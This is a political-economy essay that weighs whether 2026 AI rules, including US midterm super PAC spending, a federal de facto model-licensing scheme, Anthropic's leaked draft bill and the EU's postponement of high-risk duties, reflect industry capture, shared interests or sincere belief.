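In 2026, legislators postponed duties that AI companies disliked, as would be expected if the companies simply controlled the rules. But if they did, their candidates would also win, governments would not coerce them, and their draft bills would pass, and none of these clearly happened that year.

| Episode | *De jure* power | *De facto* power | Who gained | Fit with company control |
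|---|---|---|---|---|
| US midterms | Voters | Two rival donor networks, unions, local campaigners | Democrats and supporters of stricter rules | Poor |
| Early access to US models | President and Commerce Department | AI companies, through expertise and control of the models | Officials, and partners chosen for early access | Poor |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress | Anthropic as drafter, its critics through publicity | Nobody yet | Partial |
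| EU postponement | EU institutions and member states | Technology companies and European manufacturers | Companies that build or use high-risk systems | Good, but the official reasons fit too |

### Campaign money in the midterms

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the industry's super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards, so Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, treat the spending as a fight within the industry.

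The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary, so the effort to punish him arguably worked. But Leading the Future spent less than Public First, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

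In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had entered, by Gage's count. It spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published in the labour-left magazine In These Times, concludes that technology companies largely wasted their money.

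It is less clear that the spending failed because voters objected to it. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of that wave. Public First backed candidates of both parties in the same cause. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money from any side. Hashim (2026) likewise judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide votes outside some local contests. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people asked directly about an issue may overstate its weight.

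Gage, using a different tracker, counts $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the Tech Right, so a poor side did not beat a rich one. Some of the safety and populist money came from countervailing power in the usual sense. Guardrails Alliance, for instance, draws on teachers' unions as well as AI workers, and all five of its general-election targets lost. But much of the safety camp's funding came from Anthropic and its staff, although Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a Public First nonprofit from using the company's donations on elections.

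Election results also don't show everything that campaign money buys. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of Leading the Future's autumn money went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same strategy at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing sure winners inflates the win rate and rewards loyal lawmakers. If the strategy works, the effect will appear in votes on AI bills. But White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of it, and that public defeats reduce that fear. Hashim expects AI groups to lose influence for the same reason, and thinks a strong federal AI law is now much more likely.

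Local votes on data centres are better evidence that organised opposition can beat companies. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. Residents had *de jure* power to decide the disputed question directly, without being distracted by a candidate's party. However, it is much easier to hold a vote on whether a town wants a data centre than on how a company should test its models.

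### The government and the frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. As Just Security explains, the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and the order cited none.

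On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company could not restore them until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

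Observers with quite different politics concluded that the nominally voluntary scheme was mandatory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group sympathetic to the technology industry, called it "de facto involuntary licensing". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the centre-left Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion.

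This episode is the hardest to reconcile with company control. An administration that had promised to leave the industry alone stopped one leading company from selling its best products and restricted another's launch. The companies' expertise and wealth did not prevent it. In the 2005 theory's terms, it looks more like hold-up, with the government as the ruler.

The government's action was not necessarily selfish. The officials cited security fears, and keeping a dangerous model from hostile users could benefit nearly everyone. But outsiders cannot check whether the rules favour insiders. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August and declined to publish it, and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals. Haber and Maurer could test whether Mexico's banking rules favoured insiders because they could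 find out who got the loans. A comparable test here would require knowing which companies received early access to restricted models, and why. Until that information is available, favouritism is a reasonable worry with little evidence behind it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

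A theorist of capture would predict the first half of the episode. A company with money and expertise wrote the text of a law about itself and privately gave it to legislators. It was also the company most associated with demands for stronger rules, which lends some support to critics who doubt its motives. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had warned safety advocates that trading away state laws would seem to confirm the charge that they were "in bed with industry".

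The second half fits less well, because publicity was enough to make Anthropic retreat. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its critics had no formal power over the draft, but Anthropic needed their goodwill, and they could tell Congress that the bill lacked the safety movement's support. The critics could apply this pressure only because the draft leaked, and nobody can say how many company drafts reach legislators without a leak.

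The court requirement is more ambiguous than the backlash suggests. It would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June, when officials removed its models without first proving anything to a judge. It would also have restrained arbitrary power, and the 2005 theory treats such restraint as one of the conditions for good institutions. The standard of proof matters more than who proposed the requirement. Proof of imminent catastrophe seems too high a standard, since the point of testing a model is to find dangers before they are imminent.

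### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

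The European Commission justified the proposal by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and that many member states had not set up enforcement authorities. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had published a letter asking for much the same thing, a two-year pause. Critics saw this as a surrender. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who said the proposal would "let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU".

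Companies that build or use high-risk systems gained from the delay, while the people those systems judge have to wait longer for protection. The result matches what companies wanted more closely than in the American episodes. But the official reason for the delay was also true. The standards that firms were supposed to follow did not exist yet, and small firms without lawyers would have coped worst. The Commission's original proposal would also have started the duties earlier if the standards were ready, and a government that only wanted to please industry would not have needed to offer that. Legislators also used the amendment to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

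The official reason depends partly on industry, though. Companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count in January 2025. That gives business a large say in what compliance will mean, although it does not prove that anyone deliberately delayed the work. A better test will come in late 2027. If the standards are ready by then and legislators postpone the duties again, the Commission's explanation will not account for the new delay.

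## The case that AI rules serve common interests, and how to tell

Airlines benefit from air traffic control, but so do passengers and people who live near airports. The airlines' gain is therefore poor evidence that they captured the rules. People who think AI governance mainly solves shared problems make the same argument about AI companies, which can benefit from rules that everyone else needs too.

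The case that AI rules serve common interests starts from externalities, the effects of one party's actions on others. In *AI Governance* (2022), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that institutions can make people better off overall by discouraging actions that harm others. He would analyse a new problem by asking which externalities it involves and whether any existing body has the reach, competence and legitimacy to deal with them. With self-driving cars, the main externality is the danger that driving software poses to other road users. Traffic safety agencies are the obvious regulators, but they need new methods, such as tests in simulators, and must prepare for new dangers, such as an attacker hacking a whole fleet at once. Dafoe can explain most of this without considering who holds power.

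The argument is strongest for catastrophes. Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society. But a company worth $500 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and the release looks profitable even under the threat of lawsuits.

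The worst outcomes would also harm the people who make the rules. An engineered pandemic would kill legislators and chief executives too, so even a selfish elite has a reason to prevent one. This is consistent with the 2005 theory, in which the powerful choose good rules when they happen to benefit from them.

People who all want to avoid disaster can still come into conflict over how much risk to accept. Someone who expects to make a fortune from AI may tolerate a 2 percent chance of catastrophe that someone who expects to lose a job would refuse. Rules written by the first person will probably be too lax for the second.

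### Where shared interests run out

Dafoe thinks institutions adapt least well to issues that involve deep social conflicts, because people disagree about the goal. American conservatives and liberals, for example, want different things from social media moderation. Conflicts also arise when courts use software to predict reoffending. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor cannot treat them equally by every reasonable measure of error, so somebody has to choose a measure, and the choice favours one group. Dafoe expects AI to create more of these disputes, because it shifts decisions from people to software that politicians can inspect and change.

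Great powers can fail to govern a danger even when they agree about it. They all think nuclear war would be terrible, yet they have not cut their arsenals to a few hundred warheads, because no higher authority can enforce a deal between them. This is the commitment problem again, between states instead of within one. Using a standard model of a two-sided contest, Dafoe shows that a leader who valued winning an AI race as much as avoiding nuclear war could rationally accept up to a 33 percent chance of that war. The lack of an AI treaty is therefore weak evidence that anyone powerful prefers the danger.

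Solving a shared problem can also change who has power. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) criticises economists for recommending that governments remove market failures as quickly as possible without considering the politics. A strict licensing requirement for advanced AI might prevent accidents but leave two companies in control of the market, with more influence over the next law.

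### The economists' letter

In July 2026 a large group of economists endorsed something close to the common-interest view by signing "We Must Act Now", the statement that Noah Smith declined to sign. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), listed more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later there were nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

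The signatories, who include Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, disagree about much else. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* also lists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two AI pioneers who have argued for years about how dangerous the technology is.

This is decent evidence that people with different politics see a common problem, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the same solution. The statement is 88 words long and proposes no specific law, and Axios attributes the broad agreement to the organisers' keeping it "tight and vague". The economist John Cochrane objected that it urged policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He also said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, though the handloom weavers who lost work to steam-powered looms might have disagreed.

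*Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. Both people who sincerely feared a disaster and people who hoped to help write the guardrails would sign. Acemoglu signed because he thinks the industry's pursuit of human-level AI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He and the companies' employees may have wanted quite different things from the same sentence. The statement's call to act is also addressed only to economists, policymakers and technology leaders, and leaves out workers and voters.

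### Bargaining by AI agents

Some people think AI could let affected parties reach good deals without most of the rules. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier applies Coase's theory of bargaining to AI agents. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that governments impose crude rules because millions of people cannot find each other, agree terms and enforce them, and that AI agents acting for individuals could do this in seconds. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could set a price for diesel trucks entering the street, and a truck's agent could pay it or choose another route. Ten thousand people living near a factory could immediately form a coalition and set a joint price for its pollution. To stop one resident from holding out for a very high price, each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept,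 and software would combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Bargaining needs a starting point, as Krier acknowledges. Suppose a factory would gain $2 million by polluting, and 10,000 residents would each want $300 to put up with it, or $3 million in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory cannot afford to buy them out. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it at least $2 million, or $200 each, to stop. If they are poor and can spare only $100 each, the pollution goes ahead.

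According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), costless bargaining leads to the same outcome whoever starts with the rights, but only if wealth does not affect what people are willing to pay. The standard results for two bargainers also may not hold for many. Krier calls the allocation of starting rights a constitutional choice and leaves it to democratic politics, where, on the social conflict view, the powerful would have the most influence.

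The commitment problem is harder to solve, because easier bargaining does not create anyone who can enforce a deal about the government's own power. Krier concedes this and suggests two countermeasures: public records of deals, which would make it harder for rulers to take property unnoticed, and AI systems that could audit spending and monitor for regulatory capture. Both depend on somebody being able to punish a ruler who misbehaves, and a ruler who controls the auditing system can switch it off.

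Krier's coalitions may be a better answer than his audits. People often fail to resist a government because each waits for the others to move first. Agents that could organise thousands of people at once would give them *de facto* power, and a government that expected such resistance would have more reason to keep its promises. But this would work only if the government could not shut the agents down.

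Krier leaves catastrophic risks to the state because nobody can bargain with a person who plans to release a pathogen. His proposal therefore does least about the risks that provide the strongest case that AI rules serve common interests.

An older version of the bargaining argument relies on elections instead. The economists Gary Becker and Donald Wittman argued that wasteful rules cannot last in a democracy, because a politician can win votes by promising a better rule and sharing out the gains. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the commitment problem often prevents this. But electoral competition sometimes works on AI. In the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

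### Honest disagreement

People can also write bad rules without gaining from them. Experts disagree so widely about AI that two well-meaning legislators could consult different ones and write opposite laws. Acemoglu repeated his low forecast of AI's effects in an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, the same month he signed the economists' statement. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute traces the debate about human-level AI to 1990s science fiction and compares language models to markets and bureaucracies. The recent pace of progress makes both positions hard to defend, but people can hold them sincerely, and a legislator who accepts either has little reason to prepare for mass unemployment.

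Mistaken beliefs can also last because the policies they produce prevent anyone from correcting them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 1995 model by the economist Thomas Piketty in which people who disagree about whether effort pays choose different taxes, and then see evidence that seems to confirm their beliefs. Similarly, a country that bans AI tutors will not find out whether they would have helped its pupils.

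*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides some evidence that beliefs matter. It examines speeches on AI and work, drawn from about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Parties disagreed about whether AI threatened workers. Radical-right parties mostly presented it as an opportunity, even though earlier research links exposure to automation with support for those parties. If parties simply voiced their voters' economic interests, radical-right parties should have sounded more worried. However, they may have been serving someone else's interests, such as those of employers.

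The 2005 paper separated belief from self-interest in North Korea by asking whether leaders kept a policy after its harm had become plain to them. Most AI rules are too new for this test, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and can serve as a trial case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of its economic effects. One found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent, with smaller firms hit hardest. Another found that the market for web technology became more concentrated as websites switched to large suppliers that could afford to comply.

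Legislators drafted the law to protect people's rights, though these results alone might suggest that large technology companies had written it. Europe has kept the law, but that does not show bad faith. None of the studies measures the privacy it protects, so officials can honestly believe that its benefits outweigh its harms.

The test therefore needs evidence of what the people in charge knew. If officials kept a rule after an internal government assessment showed it was doing harm, that would be strong evidence of self-interest. Quick repeal would be weaker evidence of good intentions, because selfish rulers also drop policies that stop benefiting them.

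### Who should decide

When experts disagree this much, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects Gans's replies to seven questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter. AI companies usually describe safety as keeping systems in line with human objectives. Acemoglu asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?", since the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers or people in developing countries. Gans agrees that someone always chooses what a model learns to aim for, and that the public may not notice the resulting biases.

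Acemoglu and Gans disagree about the remedy. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that this would slow discovery and put experimentation "in the hands of the few". He doubts that most people would know about AI if the industry had taken this approach, and he thinks start-ups would have had no chance, though he admits that his connection to a start-up biases him. He would rather deal with harms after they appear.

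Gans's objection is a social conflict argument against a safety rule. If only some organisations may use powerful AI, whoever picks them gains power, as the vetting of GPT-5.6's first users showed. But his alternative works only for harms that people can recover from. A school can later fix the problems caused by a tutoring program that teaches bad algebra, but nobody can fix a catastrophe afterwards, and the bankrupt company in the earlier example could not pay for the damage.

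Acemoglu also argues that if AI is half as important as people claim, democratic institutions should determine its direction. He considers four reasons for leaving the matter to experts: politics is too polarised, AI is too complicated for most citizens, competition already disciplines the companies, and their leaders are enlightened enough to trust. He answers the first by saying that societies can overcome polarisation and sometimes unite around big challenges. The second is harder to dismiss, because although voters can sensibly decide how much risk to accept in exchange for which benefits, most are poorly placed to judge whether a particular test measures that risk.

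### Can the social conflict view be wrong?

A theorist can make the social conflict view fit almost any AI rule. They can say that incumbents wanted a strict law to keep out rivals, that they wanted a weak one to avoid the cost, or, if the government overruled them, that officials must have held the power all along. Acemoglu and colleagues open the view to this objection by accepting that efficient institutions are "one possible outcome" of conflict.

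The complaint is fair when someone identifies the powerful by looking at who won. It is much weaker if, before the result is known, they say who holds power and what those people want.

A single rule will rarely show whether AI governance serves common interests, because the same rule can solve a shared problem and favour the powerful. Grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago, an example from the Knight essay, did both. Standard grades helped all honest traders, who no longer had to inspect every load. But the grades also let the owners of grain elevators mix in just enough good grain to lift poor grain into a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked merely technical. AI standards could easily work the same way.

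Comparing many rules, or following one over time, is more informative. The three accounts then make different predictions:

| Question | Common interests | Social conflict | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms get the strictest rules? | The largest | Those that fall on powerful groups | Those that decision makers think are largest |
| Which losers get compensation? | Losers in general | Losers who could block or punish the change | Losers whom decision makers expect and think deserving |
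| When do rules change? | When evidence points to a better rule | When power shifts, or a rule stops suiting the powerful | When decision makers change their minds or new ones replace them |

A good comparison would take two harms of similar size that fall on groups with different amounts of power. The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules while banning nudification apps is suggestive, but it isn't quite such a comparison. The ban protects victims of fake nude images, who are not a powerful lobby, and this counts a little against the conflict view. But the ban probably cost large companies almost nothing. Harm is also hard to measure when companies record their compliance costs and nobody records the privacy that people gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this affects lobbying too, because companies lobby against costs they can see in their accounts.

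Politicians have barely discussed paying people who lose out from AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that compensation made up 2.3 percent of the responses to AI's effects on work that speakers raised, compared with 55.2 percent for promoting adoption and investment, 21.8 percent for regulation and restriction, and 20.6 percent for training. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI policy benefits everyone, because speeches are not laws and governments seldom compensate people for losses that have not happened yet. A policy can also be efficient in the economist's sense without compensation, as in the factory example, where the poorer residents receive nothing. A better test will be whom governments compensate once the losses occur. Compensating film studios but not call-centre workers who lost more would support the conflict view.

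Policy can change without any shift in power. Rodrik argues in *Trying to Tame the Tyranny of Political Economy* that new strategies made economic reform possible in South Korea and China, and that the biggest winners were Korea's business establishment and the Chinese Communist Party. Both the conflict view and the belief view can explain these cases, because the people in charge learned a better way to serve themselves. The most useful evidence would show that a rule harms other people but still suits those who keep it. Self-interest is a poor explanation if they then change the rule without any pressure, and a good one if they do nothing until an election or a strike.

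If, across many AI rules, the powerful got strict protection and everyone else got little against harms of equal size, that would be strong evidence against the common-interest view. The conflict view would be weakened if groups able to block a rule repeatedly accepted lasting losses of money and influence because others were at risk, without facing a threat or receiving anything in return. For example, an AI company might back a law likely to end its lead over rivals.

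The belief view would be weaker if people changed their position when their interests changed but the evidence did not. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. This is only weak evidence against the belief view, because the study did not track the same parties before and after they took office, and ministers may learn things in office that change their minds. It would be stronger evidence if a company dropped its support for mandatory testing as soon as it fell behind its competitors.
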